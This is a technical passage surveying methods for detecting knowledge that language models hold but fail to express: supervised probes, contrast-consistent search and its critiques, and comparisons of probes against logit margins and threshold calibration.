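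Gekhman and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training data, training methods or architecture, without testing any of these. The size of the gap depends both on how well a model's outputs rank the answers and on what its hidden states contain, so a model with a large gap doesn't necessarily know more than one with a small gap.

### Right answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

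For 9 percent of all questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model had never generated that answer and the team had to add it to the candidates.

A stricter count gives 7.2 percent. It includes only questions for which none of the 1,000 samples was correct in any wording, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01, and K* was 1. The Volvo question doesn't qualify, because Gemma had sampled "Volvo", which also counts as correct. The probability limit probably excludes few questions by itself, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from 1,000 samples only about four times in 100,000. Most of the difference between the two figures therefore probably comes from questions like the Volvo one, where the model produced a correct answer in other words.

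Every sample was wrong for 56 percent of the questions. This probe put the right answer clearly on top for about one in eight of those, or 7.2 percent of all questions. For the rest, the model may lack some of the facts and may hold others in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The number of wrong candidates determines how far one in eight exceeds chance. Gekhman and colleagues' counts for the marriage questions imply more than 200 different wrong answers per question. If every question had 200, random ranking would put the added answer first in about 5 of the roughly 1,090 questions where it had to be added. The probe ranked it first in about 150.

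The true chance level is somewhat higher, because some questions have few wrong candidates. A question with only four adds about as much to the number of correct answers expected by chance as 40 questions with 200 each. Anyone repeating the test should add up 1/(n + 1) across the questions, where n is each question's number of wrong candidates, instead of using the average number of candidates.

### Could the probe recognise the added answer by its form?

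The probe could beat chance by preferring cleanly written answers, without detecting any knowledge of the fact. The added answers are Wikidata names, usually clean and complete, while the model's samples include odd variants and stray text. Training could have taught the probe this preference, because every right example matched the Wikidata name and every wrong one came from sampling at a high temperature, which often produces garbled text.

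Gekhman and colleagues address part of this problem in their appendices. They processed added and sampled answers in the same way, including the hidden formatting around them. A few questions had many answers with explanations attached, and they confirmed that these did not affect the findings. But they report no control for the form of the added answer. One could test for this by adding a wrong Wikidata name, such as another bus manufacturer, to each candidate set and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

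Even so, tidiness probably doesn't explain the whole result, because "BMW" and "Stellantis" are tidy names too. The probe ranked the added answer first in about 14 percent of the questions that needed one. Picking at random among the tidy candidates would match that rate only if a typical question had about six tidy wrong answers, and 1,000 samples will often contain more.

Likelihood is an even worse explanation. In the training pairs, the right answer was the model's top choice and the wrong one was usually improbable. A probe that had learned likelihood from these pairs would have ranked a never-sampled answer near the bottom. When the team ranked candidates by how likely the model was to generate them, adding the reference answer never increased the share of questions with a K* of 1.

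In other studies, however, classifiers that use only visible features of the text have done as well as probes. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write out logical conclusions and compared probes with a classifier that saw only ten features of the text, such as length and format. For their model with 4 billion parameters, under strict labels, the text classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probe on hidden states reached 0.818. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which are easy to detect from the text. These features provide fewer clues when the answer is a short name.

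*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a similar problem with a probe that chose among four complete answers. On 39 questions that had both right and wrong answers, the probe chose correctly 34 times, where random choice would average 23. A selector that used only surface features, such as length and the presence of a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times. For 34 of the 39 questions, at least one answer never reached a readable conclusion, and avoiding that answer was often enough to choose correctly. When such answers were removed by resampling, the probe chose correctly on 27 of 32 questions, compared with about 21 expected by chance, and the surface features still did about as well.

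*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a behavioural test with a more closely matched control. The model gets only the first token of the right answer and has to produce the rest. As a control, it also gets the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type, to which it had assigned about the same probability beforehand. The test avoids scoring a complete answer that someone else has written, although a first token could also help the model guess.

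### Choosing among sampled answers

If a probe ranks answers well, a developer could sample many answers and return the one with the highest probe score. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with their 1,000 samples per question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
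| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| The same, with the right answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing answers with the probe raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points over the model's usual answer, a relative gain of 12 percent, and taking the most probable sample gave almost half of this gain. Adding the right answer to the candidates raised accuracy to 32 percent. A developer can't add the right answer without already knowing it, but the result shows how much the model's failure to produce a right answer limits selection.

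Gemma gained least from the probe, even though it had the largest gap in K. Selection uses only the top-ranked candidate, whereas K also rises when the right answer ranks above the many candidates lower down. On average, the samples contained a right answer for 44 percent of the questions, but the probe selected one for only 24 percent. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the missed answers were lucky guesses, which the model had no basis for ranking first.

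Orgad and colleagues had earlier reported much larger gains for certain types of error. They sampled 30 answers to each question and grouped the questions by response pattern, such as whether the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, alternated between a right and a wrong answer, or gave more than ten different answers. When a probe chose among the 30 samples from Mistral 7B Instruct, accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed for questions that the model usually got right, but it rose by 30 to 40 points in some of the groups where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

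Part of that rise comes from how they grouped the questions. If the same wrong answer makes up more than half of the samples, majority voting fails by definition, so almost any method that sometimes picks another answer will beat it. Random choice is a fairer baseline for these questions. The result is still relevant to the diagnosis, because if a stronger association were overriding a stored fact, we would expect the model to repeat a wrong answer and occasionally give the right one.

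A related experiment shows why error detection helps least in such cases. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict from a single answer which pattern of answers its question would produce. Across the four models, the AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for scattered answers but only 0.59 to 0.67 for repeated wrong ones. The hidden states therefore indicated much more clearly that a model was guessing than that it was repeating an error. A researcher who checks only the answers that an error detector flags may miss many like "BMW".

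### Later tests and larger models

For each question, the full procedure requires 1,000 samples, a label for every distinct answer and several kinds of score. Because of this workload, Gekhman and colleagues tested no models larger than 9 billion parameters. Later studies have tested parts of the procedure on larger models.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested selection with Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, using 32 samples per question. The probe barely beat majority voting on two datasets and fell behind on the other two:

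| Dataset | Probe | Majority vote | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| EntityQ | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| NQ-open | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA | 7.4% | 7.7% | not given here |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 74.8 and 77.8 percent across all 40 layers, so the choice of layer made little difference. These results cast doubt on probes as a way to improve answers, at least in a model that reasons before answering. They are weaker evidence about suppressed knowledge because the probe could choose only among answers the model had produced, as in the filtering test by Song and colleagues.

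Multiple-choice questions avoid this limit, because the right answer is always among the options. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The probe for the right option was more accurate than the model's own answers on every benchmark and in both model families tested. But a probe that had learned nothing would still be right a quarter of the time on questions with four options, and the wrong options come from the test writers rather than from the model's most common errors. Success on one such question is therefore much weaker evidence of knowledge than a K* of 1 over 200 sampled answers.

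The gap may also shrink as models grow. *LUMOS* covers OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and includes multiple-choice questions about entities that appear only once in the training text. On these questions, accuracy rose from 54 percent in the smallest model to 68 percent in the largest, while the probe's score was about 84 percent in both. This suggests that the larger model was better at expressing what it had stored. Accuracy and probe scores are on different scales, though, so subtracting one from the other would not measure hidden knowledge. The probe score is also an average over questions, so it doesn't show whether the right answer ranked first on any one of them.

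## Finding a truth direction without labels by contrast-consistent search

All the probes described so far learned from answers labelled right or wrong. Such a probe may learn what the labellers believe instead of what the model knows. If the labels repeat a common misconception, a direction in the hidden states that tracks popular belief will fit them better than one that tracks truth. For questions that nobody can answer yet, there are no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed **contrast-consistent search (CCS)**, which looks for a truth direction without using labels. "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question, so anything in the model that represents truth should take opposite values for the two.

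One objection to supervised probes is that they may learn the task from their labels. A probe trained by contrast-consistent search also can't do this, because its training uses no labels.

### From contrast pairs to a probe

A **contrast pair** is one question completed with two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, but the probe is trained without labels showing which is which. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the hidden state at the last token of each.

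The most obvious difference between these hidden states comes from one text ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". To stop the probe from just detecting the last word, Burns and colleagues average the hidden states of all the "Yes" texts and subtract this average from each one, then do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No", plus 1 if the text is true or minus 1 if it is false. The possible values are then 6 and 4 for "Yes", and −4 and −6 for "No". If half the texts of each kind are true, the averages are 5 and −5, and subtracting them leaves 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones.

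A linear probe then converts the two normalised hidden states, h+ and h−, into scores between 0 and 1, using the same weights for both:

p+ = sigmoid(w·h+ + b) and p− = sigmoid(w·h− + b)

Training adjusts w and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

L = (p+ − (1 − p−))² + min(p+, p−)²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to about one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when at least one of the scores is close to zero. If p+ is 0.9 and p− is 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. A probe that gives every text a score of 0.5 would have zero loss on the first term alone, but the second term raises its loss to 0.25.

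After training, p+ and 1 − p− are two estimates of the same thing, the probability that the answer is "Yes". The prediction is their average:

p = ½ (p+ + (1 − p−))

With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, this gives 0.85. Training can produce different probes depending on the random starting weights, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, which they could do without labels.

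The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same loss as 0.1 and 0.9, so reversing all of a probe's answers leaves its loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy, which uses labels for that one choice. They also suggested a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and whichever side the joint statement falls on must mean "false". *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used such conjunctions to avoid labels entirely. But researchers still commonly use labels for this step. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false output, trains CCS on unlabelled pairs and then sets the sign from its labelled training data.

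### What the original experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all from 2021 or earlier, on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting texts by topic, completing stories and answering questions about a passage. They turned each task into questions with two possible answers and sampled 1,000 examples per dataset, or 500 for the smallest, with equal numbers of each label. They used 60 percent of the examples to search for a direction and the rest to test it.

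The table gives average accuracy in percent. It leaves out the sixth model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. The models' own answers are calibrated, meaning the team moved the decision threshold until half of the answers fell on each side.

| Model | Its own answers | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
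| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS was four points more accurate on average than the models' own answers after calibration. Calibration, which adjusts the threshold for choosing an answer, had raised the accuracy of those answers from 62.8 to 67.2 percent, so it helped about as much as the further step of using the models' internal activations. CCS was also less sensitive to wording, with a standard deviation in accuracy across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers.

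The supervised probe scored another 12.5 points above CCS, so the hidden states contained much that CCS missed. CCS reached just 61.7 percent on GPT-J. This result matters most for today's chat models because GPT-J was the only one of the five models built purely to continue text from left to right. Bashkansky et al. also say CCS performs poorly on left-to-right models, though they found ways to improve it.

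To test CCS on a model that gives unreliable answers, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models' accuracy did not fall much, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

The team found that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect. So although the result looks like a model repeating falsehoods while still representing the truth, the strange format may have confused the model more than the false content did. The cause hardly matters for the diagnosis, since a knowledge-suppressed failure can have any cause. Where the team read the hidden states matters more. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which produces the answer. CCS held up when it used the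 encoder's hidden states, but with the decoder's, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, so the information seems to have been lost on the way to the output.

### Counting the answers that CCS recovers

An average gain of four points doesn't show how many of the model's wrong answers CCS corrected, because CCS may also have got some questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. Finding out requires comparing the model and the probe question by question. Suppose the model answers 67 of 100 questions correctly and the probe 71, about the averages above. In each cell of this table, the first number assumes that the probe is right whenever the model is, and the second assumes that the two make their errors independently.

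| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 67 or 48 | 0 or 19 |
| **Model wrong** | 4 or 23 | 29 or 10 |

Both versions have the same two accuracies, yet the probe recovers 12 percent of the model's errors in one and 70 percent in the other. The difference in accuracy is only a lower bound on the number of recovered answers. For T5 the difference was 12.7 points, so CCS must have recovered at least 31 percent of that model's errors. For UnifiedQA with the absurd prefix, the lower bound is 44 percent.

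To add anything, the probe must also correct a larger share of the model's wrong answers than the share of right answers it overturns. When there are only two possible answers, a coin flip corrects half of the wrong answers but overturns half of the right ones, so recovering many errors isn't enough. In the version with independent errors, the probe corrects 70 percent of the wrong answers and overturns 28 percent of the right ones.

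The comparison should also separate the model's "yes" answers from its "no" answers. The small model that answered YES to every logic question, for example, was wrong only on questions whose answer is NO. A probe that always outputs NO would correct all of those errors. It would also reverse all the model's correct answers, and only those reversals would show that the probe can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

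The cell in which the model is right and the probe is wrong also shows how often the probe misses something the model can express. If a probe fails on 19 of the 67 questions the model answers correctly, its failure on a question the model also missed is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

### Features other than truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) disputed the central claim behind CCS, that few features other than truth have the required structure. It proved that a probe can reach a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, suppose a probe gives scores of p+ = 1 and p− = 0 to every question with an even number of letters, and p+ = 0 and p− = 1 to every other question. The scores always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero, even though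 the probe's predictions show only whether each question has an even number of letters.

A second theorem covers probes whose scores are less extreme. Flipping the scores 0.9 and 0.2, by subtracting each from one, gives 0.1 and 0.8. This changes the prediction from 0.85 to 0.15 but leaves the first term of the loss at 0.01. The second term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original loss favors scores near zero but not scores near one. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and removed it by using the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p− in the second term. Both versions of the pair then have a loss of 0.02. We can therefore turn any probe into one that gives any set of answers we choose, at the same loss, by flipping its scores on some of the questions.

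The theorems don't show that a linear probe could compute every such property, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also looked at what CCS finds in practice.

Researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. The probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and many of them instead predicted the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

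This result is puzzling because the word "Banana" appears in both halves of a pair, so a probe that detects it would score them alike and have a high loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Models seem to represent some combinations of features as features in their own right, and one such combination could be "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed". This is true of the positive half of a Banana pair and the negative half of a Shed pair, and false of the other halves. The two halves of each pair therefore get opposite values, as the loss requires, and the prediction depends only on the added word. Normalisation doesn't remove the combination, because it averages over both words.

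A more realistic experiment replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, which was randomly positive or negative for each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not have represented her beliefs, since a probe could get the same result by checking whether the proposed label repeats the word she used. For a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the team had to state her view several times to get a clear effect.

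In a third experiment, Alice gave correct topics for example texts but always avoided the answer "company", because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her error on new texts about companies. This is the most worrying result for the diagnosis, because representing what different people believe helps a model predict internet text, and such beliefs are just as consistent as knowledge. But two simpler unsupervised methods kept their high accuracy in this experiment, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on three other models. "Testing probes on models whose knowledge is known in advance" covers a more direct check, which uses models trained to err in known ways.

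In these experiments, supervised probes on the same hidden states still worked well, so the states encoded the truth, but another feature was more prominent.

### How much the loss contributes

One of the simpler methods subtracts h− from h+ for each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, the top principal component. It does not require the two scores to add up to one. Burns and colleagues found that it averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, compared with 71.2 for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also tend to give the same answers, and do so more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would.

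*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) tested several methods on five datasets. Average accuracy was 71.1 percent for CCS, 73.1 percent for the top principal component and 63.9 percent for randomly chosen directions. Because the chance level for a CCS probe can be well above 50 percent, an accuracy of 65 percent reported without a random-direction baseline is very weak evidence that the probe has found a truth direction.

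Fry and colleagues also showed that the probe's prediction is above 0.5 when p+ is greater than p−, which happens exactly when w·(h+ − h−) is positive. The prediction therefore depends only on which half of the pair lies further along the probe's direction, so the true and false texts don't have to form separate groups. Contrast pairs make this comparison possible by holding the rest of the text fixed, and they seem to account for most of the method's success.

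For the same reason, a prediction of 0.85 doesn't mean the answer has an 85 percent chance of being right. On one reading-comprehension dataset, CCS scores from UnifiedQA's encoder looked much more confident than those from its decoder, but accuracy was 52 percent for the encoder and 98 percent for the decoder.

### Repairs and later versions

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training. They average the two hidden states of each pair, which keeps features the halves share, such as the word "Banana", and largely cancels features that differ, such as truth. They then use a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages, and normalise the positive and negative halves separately within each group. Among the Banana pairs, every positive half has the same combination of label and word, so subtracting the group average removes it.

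This **cluster normalisation** raised the average accuracy of CCS on Mistral 7B from 53 to 77 percent on the random-word test, and from 56 to 77 percent on the test with Alice's stated opinion. Supervised probes reached 94 and 85 percent on the same two tests. The method works only if the average of a pair contains no information about which half is true, and it can't separate the model's knowledge from that of a character the model is imitating. When the team told the model to answer as a careful professor, CCS did about ten points better than with a plain prompt, with or without normalisation.

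Other researchers rewrote the loss. Fry and colleagues project both halves of each pair onto a candidate direction of fixed length and minimise

L = (λ − 1) · D + λ · M

Here D is the average squared difference between the two projected values, M is the average square of their sum, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. A good direction puts the two values far apart and on opposite sides of zero. With the best settings, this raised accuracy to 75.6 percent, but the team needed labels to choose λ, so the comparison with CCS isn't quite fair.

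Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, also removed the random starting weights. One of their two versions finds the direction for which the products of the two projected values have the most negative sum. Halves at 2 and −2 contribute −4, halves that are both at 2 contribute 4, and halves close to zero contribute almost nothing. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is the loss of Fry and colleagues with λ at one half. Minimizing this sum is an **eigenproblem**, which standard linear algebra solves exactly. The solution is a full set of directions, each with a number, its eigenvalue, that indicates how strongly the halves contrast along that direction.

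They compared the exact solution with CCS on nine datasets, using Llama 2 7B and 30 random starts. On the easier datasets the two methods were almost equally accurate. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49 to 90 percent depending on the start, while the exact solution was 82 percent accurate every time.

The eigenvalues can also reveal a distracting feature. If one stands out, the pairs probably differ in a single respect. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, two stood out and CCS did little better than guessing. The strongest direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the right answer with 70 percent accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes. From the CCS result alone, someone might have concluded that the model couldn't answer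 these questions.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, added a check instead of a new loss. They score a statement and its opposite, each followed by "Yes" and by "No", and calculate a contradiction index, which measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives "Yes" a score of 0.85 after one statement and 0.88 after its opposite, the index is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12, or about 0.77. With scores of 0.92 and 0.14, it is about 0.20. They developed the check on harmful and harmless claims about social groups, so its value for factual questions is less clear. Still, it tests for a real weakness, because probes often fail on negated statements (see "Ruling out a probe that works out the answer itself or reads something other than truth").

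### Applying CCS to an open question

"Which company makes the Volvo B58?" has no yes-or-no answer, so we have to turn it into pairs first. If we ask about each candidate separately, for example "Does BMW make the Volvo B58?", the right answer is nearly always "No", because most of the candidates are wrong. Burns and colleagues used balanced labels in all their experiments, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail when the labels are imbalanced.

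One possible reason involves normalisation. In the earlier example, truth added 1 and falsehood subtracted 1, which gives a variance of 1 when half the "Yes" texts are true. With five wrong candidates for each right one, the variance falls to 0.56, and with 200 it falls to 0.02. Truth then contributes so little variance that CCS is more likely to settle on another feature.

Pairing the right answer with one wrong candidate at a time avoids this. Burns and colleagues did something similar with a dataset of 14 topics, offering the correct topic and a randomly chosen wrong one in random order. For the Volvo question, the prompt could list BMW as choice 1 and Volvo Buses as choice 2, and the two halves would end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". Random order keeps the labels balanced. Ending the halves in numbers also helps, because company names would change from question to question and normalisation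 couldn't remove their effect.

Each pair must contain exactly one right answer, because the loss pushes the two halves towards opposite scores. It would do this even if both were wrong, as with BMW and Stellantis, or both counted as correct, as with "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses". Someone therefore has to know the right answer to build the pairs, even though the probe is trained without labels for which half is true. The prompt also shows the model the right answer, so the test measures whether the model can recognise it. With 200 wrong candidates, comparing the right answer with each of them takes 400 texts, or 800 if every pair is shown in both orders to cancel a preference for one position. A supervised probe needs only 201 texts. K is the share of these comparisons that the right answer wins.

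The choice of training questions can also make the result misleading. Suppose we train CCS only on questions that the model got wrong, and pair each right answer with the wrong one the model preferred. The right answer is then always the less likely one, so likelihood separates the pairs as well as truth does, and a direction that tracks likelihood would satisfy the loss. If we used labels to set the direction's sign, the less likely answer would always count as "true". The probe would then appear to show that the model knew every answer, when it had only detected which answer was less likely.

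It is safer to train the probe on questions the model answered correctly, as Gekhman and colleagues do, and to set its sign on the same questions. A probe that tracks likelihood will then recover none of the questions the model failed. Random directions put through the same steps provide the baseline.

### When to prefer it to a supervised probe

When we diagnose a wrong answer, we usually know the right one, so we already have labels, and a supervised probe will usually find more than CCS. CCS is more useful when the labels are in doubt, for instance because the question concerns a popular misconception that the labellers may share, or because experts disagree. It can also check the result of a successful supervised probe. If CCS recovers the same answers, the supervised probe is less likely to have learned the task from its labels.

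A failure of CCS is only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. When Farquhar and colleagues tested the original T5 on sorting texts by topic, CCS and the simpler unsupervised methods all performed at about chance level, while a supervised probe solved the task from the same hidden states.

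## Checking whether the probe adds anything to the model's own output scores

Even if a supervised probe and contrast-consistent search agree that a model knows an answer it failed to give, the probe may be unnecessary. The model outputs a score for every token it could have produced, and these scores may favour the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. The next step is therefore to compare the probe with the output score that best identifies right answers.

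### The ladder of access

Villuri and colleagues arrange the evidence as a ladder, on which each rung requires more access to the model. The emitted answer is at the bottom, because any user can read it. Above it are the output scores, which some providers return. For a yes-or-no question, the most useful one is the **logit margin**:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

A probe on hidden states is at the top, because it requires the model's internal activations.

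If a model must choose between YES and NO and always takes the higher-scoring token, it answers YES whenever the margin m, the YES logit minus the NO logit, is positive. The probability of YES is then the sigmoid of m. P(True), computed over just "True" and "False", is likewise the sigmoid of the margin between those two tokens. The sigmoid preserves order, so the probability and the margin give the same ranking.

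The margin is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, and the forced choice depends only on the margin. Each step can lose information about the right answer but can't add any, so in principle the best possible classifier using hidden states does at least as well as the best one using the margin. But a trained probe may do much worse than the best possible classifier. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57 for linear probes, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for features computed without internal access.

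A probe shows the value of internal access only where it beats the best output score, so researchers should take as much care over the output score as over the probe. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several variants of "True" and "False", such as versions with a leading space or capitals. Its results also show that one output score isn't enough, because the better score can depend on the model. On a science benchmark, Phi-2's confidence had a smaller squared error when the model judged its own answer than when confidence came from the answer's total likelihood (about 0.21 against 0.23), but for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, likelihood did better (0.20 against 0.25). Orgad and colleagues found that focusing on the exact answer tokens helped the various error-detection methods they compared, not just probes, on almost all datasets.

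### A verdict lost at the threshold

In the logic experiment where Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES, Villuri and colleagues wrote out 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas each, which gave 600 valid conclusions. They paired each conclusion with an invalid version that differed by one edit. Most edits reversed the meaning of a statement, and the rest swapped names or exchanged parts of the sentence. The team trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every structure, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a proof structure from training.

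The probe's AUC was 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the logit margin, which needed no training. So most of what the probe could distinguish could already be distinguished from the output scores, even though none of it could be distinguished from the emitted answers.

All 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance called the **threshold offset**. The threshold that best separated valid from invalid conclusions was 2.93 logits. If the margins for the two groups formed bell curves of equal width on either side of this threshold, the typical margin would be about 3.3 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for an invalid one. These margins correspond to YES probabilities of about 97 percent and 93 percent. Invalid conclusions tended to have lower margins, but never low enough to change the model's answer from YES to NO.

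Moving the threshold should therefore correct many of the answers. Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the one left out, again rotating through all 30, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, and it requires no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

Accuracy stopped at 81 percent because the centres of the valid and invalid groups were only 1.72 standard deviations apart along the direction the model uses to choose between YES and NO. At that separation, the best threshold between two bell curves of equal width gets about 80.5 percent right. The centres were 2.28 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, so the model's own direction was somewhat worse, but the misplaced threshold caused most of the lost accuracy.

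The fitted threshold worked less well on a different wording of the question, with accuracy of 63 to 75 percent where the offsets differed by two standard deviations. An established method that estimates the bias from prompts with no real content reached only 55.9 percent, because the estimate changed with the choice of placeholder. These results favor estimating the threshold from real questions in the same format.

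Showing the model four worked examples raised accuracy to 81.4 percent, almost exactly what the fitted threshold achieved. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore seem to have worked mainly by centring the margins on zero, with little effect on how well the model distinguished valid from invalid. When the model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, accuracy reached 90.2 percent. No threshold on the original margins came close to that, so reasoning probably added computation as well.

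Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording, answer labels and option order across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance once the offset passed about two standard deviations. The margin's AUC varied much less than accuracy did.

These were all small models, but larger models show the bias too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models can still strongly favour one answer, "yes" for some models and "no" for others. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a single "yes" combines a verdict, a preference for a word and a preference for an option's position. It tests ten frontier models by varying each of these separately, and researchers can do the same when they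 measure a logit margin.

### Larger models and reversed labels

The table shows the logic results for three sizes of Qwen3. "Forced choice" means the model had to pick YES or NO, whichever scored higher.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
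| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's free answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, so the gap does not show that it was worse at logic. It was 93.7 percent accurate on the rest. Reading the margin avoided the problem of missing answers.

The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.010 and then 0.008 in the larger ones. The 4B model answered 82 questions wrongly, and the probe got 52 of them (63.4 percent) right. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0 percent, only 1.8 percentage points above the model's, so it must also have got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly.

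When the answer labels were changed so that the 4B model had to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. No threshold could fix this, and fitting one left accuracy at about 50 percent. Reversing the scores would turn 0.03 into 0.97, but we would need some labelled examples to know to reverse them. A researcher who compared a probe with this margin alone would wrongly conclude that finding this information required internal access, when the output already contained it.

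### Three diagnoses

Suppose a model's answers are no better than chance. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations by comparing the margin with the probe:

| Diagnosis | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Expected effect of a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Repairs many answers |
| Misaligned readout | Near 0.5 | High | None |
| Absence | Low | About as low | None |

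In **miscalibration**, the output scores rank the answers well but fall on the wrong side of the threshold. In a **misaligned readout**, the hidden states contain the verdict, but the model reads its answer from a direction that doesn't capture it. In **absence**, the margin ranks the answers poorly and the probe does no better. Miscalibration and a misaligned readout both produce knowledge-suppressed failures. Absence suggests a knowledge-absent failure but doesn't prove one, since a linear probe can miss information that the model holds in another form.

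A real case can involve more than one problem. In the logic task, the smallest model was mainly miscalibrated, but the probe's lead of 0.076 suggests that the readout was also slightly misaligned. The reversed labels don't fit any row of the table, because an AUC near zero means the margin carries a lot of information with the wrong sign.

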